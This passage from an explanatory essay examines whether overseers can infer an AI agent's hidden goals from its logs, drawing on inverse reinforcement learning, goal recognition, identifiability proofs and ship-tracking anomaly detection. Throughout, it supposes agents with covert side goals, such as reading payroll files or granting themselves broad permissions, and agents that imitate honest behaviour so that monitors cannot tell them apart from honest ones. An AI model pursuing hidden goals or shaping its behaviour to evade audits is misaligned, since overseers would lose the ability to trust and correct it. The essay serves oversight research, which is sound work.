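The sums run over the situations that could come next. Because V is a linear function of the rewards, these conditions are linear inequalities, and standard software can solve them. But many rewards satisfy them, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell therefore look for rewards under which the agent's choices beat the next-best ones by a wide margin, and add a penalty to keep the rewards small and simple.

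Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms require the agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) observes that the whole policy is usually unavailable, while recordings of behaviour are much easier to get. The third algorithm works from sampled trajectories, which are records of the agent's behaviour over time, but it still assumes that the agent acts optimally.

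Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that assumption. In their model, better tracks are more probable, but worse ones remain possible:

P(track) ∝ exp(θ · f(track))

The list f(track) counts features of the track, and θ gives each feature a weight. For a driver, the features might be miles of motorway and the number of left turns. For a software agent, they might be files opened outside the project folder and changes to permissions. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, computes the average feature counts they predict, and compares these with the recorded averages. If the agent changed permissions more often than predicted, the algorithm raises the weight on permission changes. It repeats this process until the averages match. Many probability distributions would match the recorded averages, and the method chooses the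 one with maximum entropy, which is the most spread out. The formula is exact when actions have predictable results, but is an approximation when chance affects what happens next.

This model is close to the noisy-rational model, but it learns rewards from data instead of using costs that the overseer supplies. It also adds up the probabilities of all the plans that fit the observed actions, so it avoids the error in Ramírez and Geffner's example of four equal plans. Once the weights are learned, an observer can use them to recognise goals by calculating how probable a partial route is for each possible destination. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, describes a model of this type trained on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers. An auditor investigating one incident may have much less data, perhaps a single log.

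Some later methods produce a probability distribution over reward functions instead of one best estimate. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) do this by combining prior knowledge with the observed actions. An auditor could use the distribution to see whether a reward for gaining access is well supported or just one of many that fit the actions.

The missing-goal problem remains for covert goals, because the overseer must now choose features instead of listing goals and may leave out the relevant one. If no feature records whether a file contains salaries, no weight can reveal an interest in salaries, and the algorithm will attribute the agent's behaviour to whichever listed features correlate with it. Giving every situation its own reward avoids the need to choose features, but then the data must cover an enormous number of situations.

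### Learning how agents really behave

The noisy-rational model treats departures from the most efficient route as random, but many are habits. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a person who can reach the grocery by two equally short routes and always takes the one that starts north, through a park. One morning they walk east. A recogniser that uses only distance rates the grocery and the workplace as equally likely, but the person's habit makes the workplace more likely.

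GRAIL learns such habits from demonstrations. For each candidate goal, it trains a separate policy to imitate recorded tracks of an agent pursuing that goal. Given a new partial track, it computes the average distance between each policy's predicted actions and the actual ones, then picks the goal whose policy has the smallest error. Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of training the policies. The simplest, behavioural cloning, learns to copy the demonstrated action in each situation. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains the imitator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the imitator's tracks from the real ones. The third method also learns a reward function.

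One experiment reproduced the park example in a 9-by-9 grid world with two goals and an agent that preferred one of several equally short routes. All three versions of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly from the first 20% to 40% of the track. GRAQL, an earlier method that learns the value of actions by trial and error and assumes the agent acts on those values, did about as well as guessing.

A harder test had six goals, and in one version the agent wasted time by spinning around before every move. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate and have a maximum of 1.

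| Agent's behaviour | Method | 10% seen | 20% seen | 30% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful | GRAQL | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Wasteful | GRAIL, cloning | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Wasteful | GRAIL, GAIL | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Optimal | GRAQL | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Optimal | GRAIL, cloning | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Optimal | GRAIL, GAIL | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Learning from demonstrations helps most when the agent wastes effort. When the agent behaves optimally, cloning does worse than GRAQL, whose assumption of optimality then holds. The averages are only a rough guide because results for both methods varied widely between runs. GRAQL's average of 0.57, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.26. In a second setting, a simulated robot arm with four possible targets, cloning handled noisy movements best when the recogniser was given just 2% of each track.

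GRAIL's demonstrations and test tracks came from the same artificial agent, with the same quirks, and each demonstration was correctly labelled with its goal. An auditor would rarely have this advantage. An agent with a covert goal doesn't supply labelled examples. Experimenters can make some by planting hidden tasks, as Storf and colleagues did, but an agent given a hidden task may behave differently from one that formed the plan itself. Elhadad and colleagues also state that GRAIL assumes a complete list of candidate goals, and they leave the case of an unlisted goal to future work.

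*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the list of candidates. Its method, ROTE, gives the model a record of what an agent did and asks for short Python programs that would behave the same way, such as "find a toy, carry it to a chair, repeat". ROTE generates about 30 programs and weighs them by Bayes' rule. Each program's prior is the probability the language model gave to its text. A program then gains weight when it predicts the agent's actual move and loses weight when it is wrong, with a small allowance for random errors. ROTE predicts the agent's next action by a weighted vote of the programs.

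In a grid world where agents could move and carry coloured blocks, ROTE used about 20 observed steps to predict the next ten. For agents that followed one of ten scripts, it predicted up to 52% of actions correctly, compared with 34% for the best language model that predicted actions directly and about 17% for random guessing among the six actions. For human players, it predicted 30% to 33% correctly, against 18% for direct prediction. In a household simulator, given nearly the whole sequence of actions, it predicted which of 19 tools a language-model agent would use next with 54% accuracy, against 33% for direct prediction. Jha and colleagues kept the history at about 20 steps in the grid world, so their results don't show how accuracy grows with the share of actions seen.

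AutoToM, a competing method that uses a language model to propose goals and beliefs and then applies inverse planning, did much worse, scoring at most 20% on the scripted agents. But it scored exactly zero with two of the three language models tried, which looks more like a software failure than evidence against inverse planning.

ROTE's programs predict actions, and they can do this well without specifying a goal. ROTE predicted human players' actions about as accurately as human observers did. It did better on repetitive patterns such as walking up and down, but people did better when a player had an aim, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, and these are the cases that matter most in an audit of goals. ROTE's programs lost some accuracy on new grid layouts but still transferred better than the rival methods, which would help an overseer who wants to know what an agent will do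 elsewhere.

### Applying these methods to software agents

Bayes' rule applies easily to logs of language-model agents, and the problems come mostly from its inputs. Ramírez and Geffner's method can also still handle missing entries, which is useful because real logs are patchy. Overseers of software agents usually know one candidate goal for certain, the assigned task, if the deployer shares it.

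Planners need a description of every available action's requirements and effects. Ramírez and Geffner could write one for 180 hacking actions, but nobody could write a complete one for an agent that runs its own scripts. Grouping actions into types makes the problem manageable. Jha and colleagues did this in the household simulator by predicting only which tool the agent would pick. Doing the same with a software agent would discard most of the evidence, because reading the quarterly figures and reading the payroll may both appear as calls to the same file-reading tool.

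Action costs are just as difficult to estimate. Counting steps makes sense in a maze, but a language-model agent may reread files, rerun tests and write unrequested scripts with little effort. The word-tower results suggest that a method that works well with exact costs can perform badly with rough ones. Learning costs from many jobs the same model has done with known goals, as GRAIL would, is probably better than counting steps. An overseer who can query the model could produce these demonstrations on demand, but one with only telemetry needs a large archive of past jobs, which goes out of date when the provider changes the model.

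An agent's goals are also harder to infer when it lacks information about its environment. Ramírez and Geffner assume that the agent and observer have complete knowledge of the starting situation, and the maze experiments assume that the agent can see everything. A software agent often doesn't know where a file is. If it opens the payroll folder while looking for sales figures, a recogniser that assumes the agent already knew the folder's contents will overestimate its interest in salaries. Every method in this section also assumes that the agent isn't choosing its actions to mislead the observer.

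Language models could list more candidate goals, and more varied ones, than a human overseer would, but they leave goals out too. When ROTE's language model summarised the movements of an agent that was patrolling a grid, it described them as essentially random exploration. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested directly how well language models name goals, using 500 problems from five standard planning domains. It gave the models a user's plan and some of the user's goals, and asked for the full set. The task resembles an audit in which the overseer knows the agent's assignment and suspects the agent has other goals, except that the user has left some goals unstated without trying to hide them.

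With the better of two prompts, Qwen3.5-27B found between 44% and 75% of the unstated goals, depending on the domain. It named all of them, with no false additions, in only 15% to 56% of cases. Gemma-4-26B found 30% to 49% of the goals. Qwen invented goals in 5% to 25% of its answers, and Gemma in 7% to 22%. Both models are small by current standards, and the strongest models would probably do better. In an audit, an invented goal could amount to a false accusation, so the auditor would still need to score each proposed goal against the log. Sikes and Sreedharan found that letting the models ask a simulated user questions greatly improved the results in some domains. An overseer with only telemetry can't question the agent, and an agent with a covert goal might not answer truthfully.

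## Why the same actions fit many goals

Even if an overseer has a complete list of candidate goals, exact costs and an endless log, the agent's actions may fit several goals equally well. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability, which is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. Behavioural data usually wouldn't single out one goal, and researchers have proved how much ambiguity remains under different assumptions about the agent. Some of this ambiguity makes no difference to an overseer because the competing goals predict the same choices in every situation, but the rest matters a good deal because the goals agree only in the situations the log covers.

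### Rewards that predict the same choices

Any behaviour could come from an agent that doesn't care what happens, because a reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no experiment can rule this out, because an indifferent agent may happen to behave exactly like one that cares. In practice an overseer can usually dismiss indifference, since an agent that chose at random would be very unlikely, for example, to open the payroll folder in each of 200 jobs. Amin and Singh also prove that an optimal agent's behaviour never changes when you add a constant to every reward or multiply every reward by the same positive number, as in a switch from dollars to cents.

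Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a less obvious family of equivalent rewards. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state s a number. Then add this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The optimal behaviour stays the same.

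A small example has three states: the agent is working on a report, has the payroll file open, or has finished. Finishing from either of the first two states earns 10, every other action earns 0, and γ is 0.9. Φ is 5 when the payroll file is open and 0 otherwise. An action's total value is its immediate reward plus 0.9 times the best total value available from the next state.

| State | Action | Original reward | New reward | Original total | New total |
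|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Finish | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Working | Open the payroll | 0 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Payroll open | Finish | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Payroll open | Go back to work | 0 | −5 | 9 | 4 |

Under both rewards, an agent at work does best to finish without opening the payroll, and an agent with the payroll open does best to finish at once. The choice of 5 doesn't matter. Along any route from a starting state s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards come to

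[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with a term in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels with a term in the third, and so on to the end of the route. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), because the finished state has a potential of 0. (If the agent never finishes, discounting shrinks the last term towards zero.) The total for every route from s₀ changes by the same amount, so the best route is still the best. In the table, both totals for an agent with the payroll open fall by exactly 5.

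An optimal agent with the new rewards never opens the payroll from work, even though the reward for doing so is 4.5. Someone who read only the rewards might think that the agent likes opening it. The two reward functions predict the same behaviour in every other environment too, as long as γ stays the same, so an overseer doesn't need to tell them apart. But single entries in an inferred reward function are a poor guide to the agent's goals, so the overseer should ask which choices the whole function predicts.

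Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other change to the reward apart from positive scaling is guaranteed to preserve the optimal behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the theorem, describes a learning program that researchers rewarded for steering a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise for steering away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. An agent that can repeatedly collect reward from a side goal, like this one, will reveal that goal through its behaviour in some environments, but the environment in the overseer's log may not be one of them.

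### What each kind of record leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains undetermined for many kinds of data, given an unlimited supply from one fixed environment. These are the cases closest to an audit:

| Unlimited data on | What stays open |
|---|---|
| An optimal agent's choices in every state | Any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions best in every state |
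| An optimal agent's tracks | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states it visits, which leaves the rewards elsewhere almost free |
| A noisy-rational agent's choices in every state | The potential, and how an action's average reward is split among its possible results |
| A noisy-rational agent's tracks | The potential, the split among results, and all rewards for steps that the agent can never reach |

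An agent that makes occasional mistakes reveals more about its goals than a perfect one. A perfect agent's log shows only that it ranked finishing the report above opening the payroll. A noisy-rational agent will sometimes open the payroll, and how often it does so indicates how close the two options are in reward. To measure that gap, the overseer must know the agent's reliability, β, because doubling every reward and halving β produces identical behaviour. The mistakes must also follow the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues concede that real behaviour rarely fits such models exactly.

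An auditor's uncertainty about an agent's rewards comes mostly from the places the agent doesn't go. If an optimal agent never enters the payroll folder, its log is consistent with almost any rewards for actions inside, as long as they don't make entering worthwhile. If permissions block every attempt to open the payroll file, the log is consistent with any reward for opening it, however large, because the agent can't succeed.

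The reward inferred from an agent's past behaviour starts to matter when somebody widens the agent's permissions. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's possible results have different probabilities in a new environment, then for any average reward, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that average in the new environment. A reward learned before the change therefore guarantees nothing about behaviour after it. The proof requires rewards that can depend on an action's result as well as on the action, which is reasonable in an audit, where a goal is an outcome.

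### When the agent's competence is unknown

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about people, whose mistakes are systematic, but their argument applies to any agent of unknown rationality. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward R and a planner p, which converts the reward into actions, including mistaken ones. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

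Any reward at all is then compatible with any behaviour, since the planner might ignore the reward. There is also a neater construction. Let −p be the planner that does with each reward what p would do with its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

An agent that plans well and whose goal is to get reports written behaves exactly like one whose goal is to prevent them but which gets every decision backwards. This is true in every environment, so watching the agent in more environments doesn't show which goal it has.

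Preferring the simpler explanation does not rule out the reversed one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. The reversed explanation adds only two minus signs to that program, so it is about as simple as the original. Some useless explanations are probably simpler than either. In one, the agent always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever it actually did. They argue that a sensible account of a person is more complex because it has to specify the size of each bias, but they offer this as a conjecture. The result about reversed explanations doesn't depend on that conjecture, although it does require a programming language in which a minus sign adds little length.

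In practice, auditors face a milder problem than the perfectly perverse agent. They have to tell carelessness from a hidden aim, and entry 4 of the Terraform log fits either. An overseer will suspect too many agents if they assume competence and too few if they assume carelessness. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to bring "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They infer that people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about each other's motives. It is much less clear whether the same assumptions suit language models.

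### A useless key in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with public weights, in mazes drawn in text. The model could see the whole maze and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way and the model needed a key. In others, the researchers removed the door but left the key, or put a useless key on one of two equally short paths. They ran about 100 trials of each type.

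| Maze | Took the key | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door, key needed | 100% | 100% |
| No door, useless key | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two paths, useless key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| The same two paths, no key | – | 75.5% |

In the maze with a useless key and no door, fewer than 3% of the agent's moves were suboptimal. Of those few, 75% went towards the key, but a random wrong step also has a fair chance of going that way. The lower success rate on the two-path maze is a difference of about four runs in a hundred, which could easily be luck. The preference for the path with the key looks more reliable. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of the games in its training data.

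If every maze had a locked door, a log would show the agent taking the key every time, and nobody could tell whether its goal was to get the key or just to get through the door. Removing the door shows that its goal was mostly to get through, though it still has some tendency to go to the key. That tendency could be called a weak goal or a habit from training. The trials don't show which description is better, but both predict more detours to keys.

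The researchers also trained classifiers to decode the agent's map of the maze from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, which suggests that many apparent lapses came from mistaken beliefs about the maze. Some of these matches must be coincidence because there are only four possible moves, and the classifiers identified only about 70% of squares correctly. Changing the activations at a single layer did not change the agent's moves, so the evidence linking the map to the behaviour is still only correlational.

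Arghal and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests alone cannot determine an agent's goal-directedness. They seem to be right about the wrong moves, because an overseer who saw only the moves couldn't have told whether the agent had a bad map or a different goal. But the tests that showed the agent was drawn to the key were purely behavioural, and they worked because the researchers could remove the door.

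### Predicting behaviour in a new setting

An overseer could stop trying to identify the agent's goal and only try to predict what the agent will do when conditions change. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) examine how far that is possible. Their observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances, and how well each outcome scored on the agent's own goal. The observer therefore knows the goal but not what the agent believes about cause and effect.

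The main assumption, called grounding, is that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it. A second assumption is that the agent picks the decision it expects to score best. An agent is weakly predictable in a changed environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision there, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

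The first theorem covers a change that fixes some circumstance at a known value. The observer has data from the cases where the circumstance had that value naturally, but has to guess about the rest. To rule out decision B, the observer picks a rival decision A and assumes that, in the unseen cases, A does as badly as possible and B does as well as possible. If A still does better than B overall, no belief that fits the data would lead the agent to choose B. If no rival passes this test, some set of beliefs fits everything observed and makes B the best choice.

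Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, numbered 0 and 1. Doctors want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to a particular level. In the existing data, 40% of patients had that level naturally. Among them, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. The other 60% had a different blood pressure, and nobody knows how they would respond at the new level.

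- At worst, treatment 1 works only for the 40% (a score of 0.4). At best, treatment 0 works for half of the 40% and all of the 60% (0.8). The gap is −0.4.
- At worst, treatment 0 works only for half of the 40% (0.2). At best, treatment 1 works for everyone (1.0). The gap is −0.8.

The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other treatment had a worst-case gap above zero. Neither treatment has one, so the observer can't rule out either. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit the data equally well. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 0 works for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. If more than two thirds of the original patients had naturally had the new blood pressure, with the same success rates, the observer could have ruled out treatment 0.

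Relaxing the assumptions makes the worst-case gaps wider:

| Assumption about the AI | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts effects exactly and pursues the recorded outcome | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its predictions are slightly off | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of recorded successes as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues something with no known relation to the recorded outcome | −1 | −1 |

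A gap of −1 is the lowest possible, so the data rule out nothing. The last row of the table describes an auditor who suspects a covert goal. Only someone who already knows the agent's goal can make the predictions in the first row, and the audit is supposed to discover that goal. The gap also falls to −1 when the agent learns that its environment has changed but the change is completely unspecified. Data from several environments can narrow the gaps but don't always exclude a decision.

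Observing an agent's behaviour can leave some questions about its intentions unanswered, even when its environment doesn't change. Bellot and colleagues define an agent as intending to be fair if it believes an outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. They prove that any observed behaviour is compatible with that belief, so an auditor can never establish from behaviour alone that the agent intended to be unfair.

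### Whether goals belong to the agent or to the description

Rajcic and Søgaard would expect these results. They discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that to say a system has a goal is to adopt a description because it predicts well. On this view, if several descriptions predict well in their own contexts, there is no further fact about which goal is the real one. This is why they doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, and whether it is goal-directed towards the black hole depends on how the observer sets up the model.

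They doubt that looking inside the system will settle which goal it has. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. However, raw weights are hard to interpret, and activations were more informative in the maze study.

Bellot and colleagues are content with a description that predicts behaviour well. They say that a bear hibernates as if it believed cold makes food scarce. This description lets people anticipate how bears will respond to a changing climate. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this practical view, as long as researchers state their modelling assumptions and use it only in suitable settings.

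The description must also predict behaviour in situations the overseer hasn't yet seen. An honest goal and a covert one can predict every action in the log equally well but imply different behaviour once the agent can open the payroll file. The proofs are most discouraging about predicting behaviour in these unseen situations.

### What narrows the set

The most powerful way to distinguish between goals that fit the same actions is to watch the agent in different environments. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y a little and pass through y when doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls distinguishes between these explanations. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. A side goal could stay hidden in the same way until it conflicts with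 the assigned task.

They also prove how much an experimenter with complete control could learn. The experimenter has the agent choose between many pairs of states at once and keeps the winners for the next round, as in a knockout tournament. This finds the state that the agent values most, and a similar tournament finds the one it values least. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent switches, which shows where that state lies on the scale from worst to best. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so about 27 would be enough for 1,000 states and a precision of one hundredth of the scale.

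Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh limited themselves to building walls in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the many methods they tried had an error of more than 5 on at least one square. They did better with a series of mazes, choosing each one to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

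Amin and Singh reach this more optimistic conclusion because they assume an optimal agent, which rules out the planner that gets everything backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann don't make that assumption, and they say that more environments may not help. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language-model agents act optimally or generalise perfectly to new environments. Varied environments should still help with an imperfect agent, as the maze without a door did, but they won't determine its rewards to within a hundredth of the scale.

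A reader of passive logs can't choose the agent's environments, but a long record contains some variation in them. If the agent that keeps granting itself broad permissions does so only after narrower ones have failed, it probably wants to avoid permission errors. If it still does so in months when narrow permissions work the first time, that explanation becomes weaker. This comparison requires records from many jobs, correctly attributed to one agent running on one model. The deployer also picks the jobs for business reasons, so the situation that would distinguish an honest goal from a covert one may never come up.

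An overseer who only reads telemetry cannot carry out chosen interventions. One who can query the model can rerun a job with one detail changed. A platform can similarly refuse a request or plant a decoy file on its own systems and watch what the agent does next, but it is then no longer a passive observer.

An overseer who has only a log can still limit in advance which goals count as plausible. The overseer can start from the assigned task, add the kinds of misbehaviour that experimenters have already seen in similar models, and give little weight to anything stranger. It also helps to limit how incompetent the agent could plausibly be. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method that first measures what an agent can do in controlled tasks, then compares its behaviour with the best an agent of that ability could do. With only a log, the overseer can only approximate this method, using old jobs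 whose goals are known.

The overseer often can't use the log to correct these prior limits if they are wrong. If an honest goal and a covert goal predict the same actions in every recorded situation, whether by chance or because the agent is imitating honest behaviour, Bayes' rule does not change the overseer's initial odds between them.

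## Flagging departures from normal behaviour in ship tracking

An overseer who can't tell which goal an agent has may still notice that it is behaving unusually. Ship tracking relies heavily on this. A coastguard can't list every reason a tanker might stop in open water, but it can learn where tankers usually stop and investigate stops elsewhere. Authorities already use software for this. The European Maritime Safety Agency's notice *Automatic Detection and Alert Triggering of Ship Behaviour* (2018) describes algorithms that look for certain patterns of ship behaviour to support safety, security, border protection and fisheries control.

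Software that flags unusual ship behaviour joins AIS messages into tracks, models normal traffic from past tracks, and tests new tracks against the model. Most large ships must carry AIS, so there is plenty of data, but it is messy. In *AIS-LLM*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2025) cleaned two and a half years of messages from the waters around the Greek port of Piraeus to train a detector built around a language model. They deleted records of speeds above 30 knots, moored ships and positions within a nautical mile of the coast. They started a new track whenever a ship had been silent for more than 30 minutes, and filled in positions at one-minute intervals. Some cleaning is unavoidable, but it discards possible evidence, because an impossible speed may come from a forged position and a long silence may be deliberate.

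### Testing a ship that went silent

Suppose a ship switches off its AIS transponder and switches it back on twelve hours later. To judge whether it kept to its route in between, d’Afflisio (2022), in *Maritime anomaly detection based on statistical methodologies*, built a test on a model of how ships move. Simpler models let a ship's velocity wander at random, so the range of positions they predict soon becomes enormous. Real crews steer back towards a chosen speed and course. The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a mean-reverting model, includes this correction:

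dv = γ(v₀ − v)dt + σdW

Here v is the ship's velocity and v₀ is the velocity the crew is trying to keep. Random disturbances (dW) push the ship off this velocity with strength σ, and γ sets how quickly it returns. The variance of the predicted position grows in proportion to time, whereas in the simpler models it grows with the third or fourth power of time. d'Afflisio checked the model against two months of Mediterranean traffic. For one 270-metre tanker, its prediction 20 hours ahead was closer to the true position than the simpler model's, and its uncertainty was orders of magnitude smaller.

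The test compares two explanations: either the ship kept to v₀, or it changed velocity while it was silent. In its basic form, the test uses only the last report before the silence and the first one after it. Each report has four numbers, for position and velocity in two directions. From the first report and v₀, the model predicts the second. Let d be the observed report minus the predicted one. The covariance matrix C describes how widely d normally varies, including measurement error. The test statistic is

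L = dᵀC⁻¹d

If d were a single number, L would be the squared error divided by its variance. The test is a likelihood ratio test. For any reappearance, some change of velocity could fit perfectly, so the result depends only on how well v₀ fits. The overseer raises an alarm when L exceeds a threshold τ.

For a ship that kept to v₀, L follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, one for each number in d. The false-alarm rate is the chance that L exceeds τ anyway:

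exp(−τ/2) × (1 + τ/2)

The overseer can therefore choose a false-alarm rate and solve for τ. One of d'Afflisio's simulated ships travels at 8 metres per second and goes silent for 12 hours, in which it should cover about 346 km. With her settings, the standard deviation of its position at the end works out at about 2.3 km in each direction. If the ship reappears at its expected speed and course, the thresholds mean the following:

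| False-alarm rate | Threshold τ | Distance from the expected position that raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.3 | 8.4 km |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23.5 | 11.2 km |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 33.4 | 13.3 km |

According to the formula, adding five kilometres of tolerance reduces the false-alarm rate to one in a million, but only for ships that move exactly as the model assumes, on a route the overseer knows. A storm or an engine fault would break those assumptions, probably far more often than once in a million voyages.

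The test's detection rate depends on where the ship reappears. In one simulation, the ship makes a detour in four legs and returns close to where it should have been. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, d'Afflisio's formulas imply that the test would catch this detour only about 11% of the time. One radar sighting while the ship was well off its route would raise that rate above 99%. Two radar sightings late in the detour, when the ship had almost rejoined its route, would instead lower it from 11% to about 7%, because they add more noise than evidence. A version of the test that is given the number and timing of the legs avoids this drop. Similarly, a log that shows only the state of a company's files before and after an agent's job can miss changes that the agent made and later reversed.

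d'Afflisio also tried the test on a real cargo ship in the Pacific, deleting part of its AIS track to imitate a silence. The ship had drifted for about 14 hours for no apparent reason, and the test flagged the gap with the threshold set for one false alarm in a million. Elsewhere on the voyage, the same ship drifted again, and four tuna boats each spent about 12 hours some 30 metres from it, close enough to transfer cargo. The ship's own track shows it drifting both times. Only the other boats' tracks suggest a motive for the second stop.

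### Learning what is normal for an area

d'Afflisio's test requires an expected route for each ship. A learned detector can instead model all the traffic in an area. Gräupl, Reisenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning and Trajectory Compression for Enhanced AIS Coverage*, used a detector called M³fed, which learns the usual positions, speeds and directions of ships from past AIS data. It stores them as Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell-shaped curves. Each curve covers a cluster of common values, such as northbound traffic in a shipping lane at about 12 knots. A record that fits none of the clusters well counts as an anomaly.

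Gräupl and colleagues trained the detector on a year of data from the Danish Maritime Authority, then ran it on records from 3 July 2018. It flagged only 5,920 of 168,829 records (3.5%), but these came from 72 of the 94 vessel identities (77%). Most of the flagged records occurred in sequences, so an officer could treat each sequence as one event. Grouping them this way would not reduce the number of ships flagged that day, and ships have many innocent reasons to slow down or turn.

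The number of alarms also depends on how much of the record is kept. The detector was part of a system that a ship at sea uses to collect AIS messages and forward them to shore over a slow radio link, so the system has to drop most of them. When it kept a quarter of the positions, only 1,616 of the 5,920 anomalies remained. A version that gave priority to ships with recent anomalies preserved 3,045. Agents also produce large logs, and an overseer who deletes parts of them to save space may lose much of what a detector would have flagged.

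Gräupl and colleagues do not report whether any of the 72 identities belonged to a ship that was doing anything wrong. This is a common weakness, because confirmed cases are scarce. Park and colleagues tested their detector on anomalies they had generated themselves. It outperformed four rival models, with a precision of 0.66 and a detection rate of 0.44, but still missed more than half of the anomalies. The precision figure is a poor guide to the reliability of alarms at sea, because the researchers chose how many anomalies to include. d'Afflisio's Pacific ship was real, but its silence was simulated. Bavikadi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sea-cret Agents*, say they know of no academic work tested against confirmed positions of "dark" vessels, which are ships that hide from AIS.

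Artificial anomalies are practical because researchers know which tracks contain them. But good results on them show only that a detector can find the kinds of departure its designers imagined. The side tasks that Storf and colleagues planted for AI agents have the same limitation, although an agent at least has to carry out the task, while researchers can create a ship anomaly just by editing the track.

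### When silence is suspicious

A gap in an AIS track has several possible causes. The crew may have switched off the transponder, or it may have broken. The Earth's curvature may have put the ship out of range of coastal antennas, or the waters may have been so crowded that the radio channels were overloaded. The most direct check is whether receivers were picking up other ships nearby at the time. If they were, poor reception is an unlikely explanation, but an equipment fault is still possible.

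In *Identification of suspicious behaviour through anomalies in the tracking data of fishing vessels* (2022), Rodríguez, Irigoien and colleagues looked for places where gaps in vessels' position reports were too common to be random. They found about 770,000 gaps of more than 24 hours in the 2014 tracks of fishing vessels, not counting time in port. They divided the sea into cells half a degree wide and randomly distributed each vessel's gaps among the cells it had visited, in proportion to how many reports it had sent from each. They did this 1,000 times and kept the cells where fewer than 1% of the random runs reached the real count. For example, a vessel with ten gaps that sent a fifth of its reports from one cell should have about two gaps there, and eight would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

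About 169,000 silences, or 22%, from roughly 16,000 of the 78,000 vessels analysed, passed this filter. Many occurred along the edges of marine protected areas, such as the one west of Scotland, or near the limits of national fishing zones. The share of reports followed by silence more than doubled around 200 nautical miles from shore, where national waters usually end, mostly because of vessels at least 40 metres long. Rodríguez and colleagues think the pattern at protected areas and at the edges of productive fishing zones clearly points to illegal fishing.

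That conclusion is stronger than the method supports. The random model assumes that a silence is equally likely to follow any report, but reception varies from place to place. If a patch of sea had consistently poor reception, every vessel that entered it would go quiet near the same edge, and those silences would pass the filter. This could explain some of the clusters in busy waters off East Asia. It is a less plausible explanation for the rise at 200 nautical miles, because there is no obvious reason for radio reception to change at a legal boundary.

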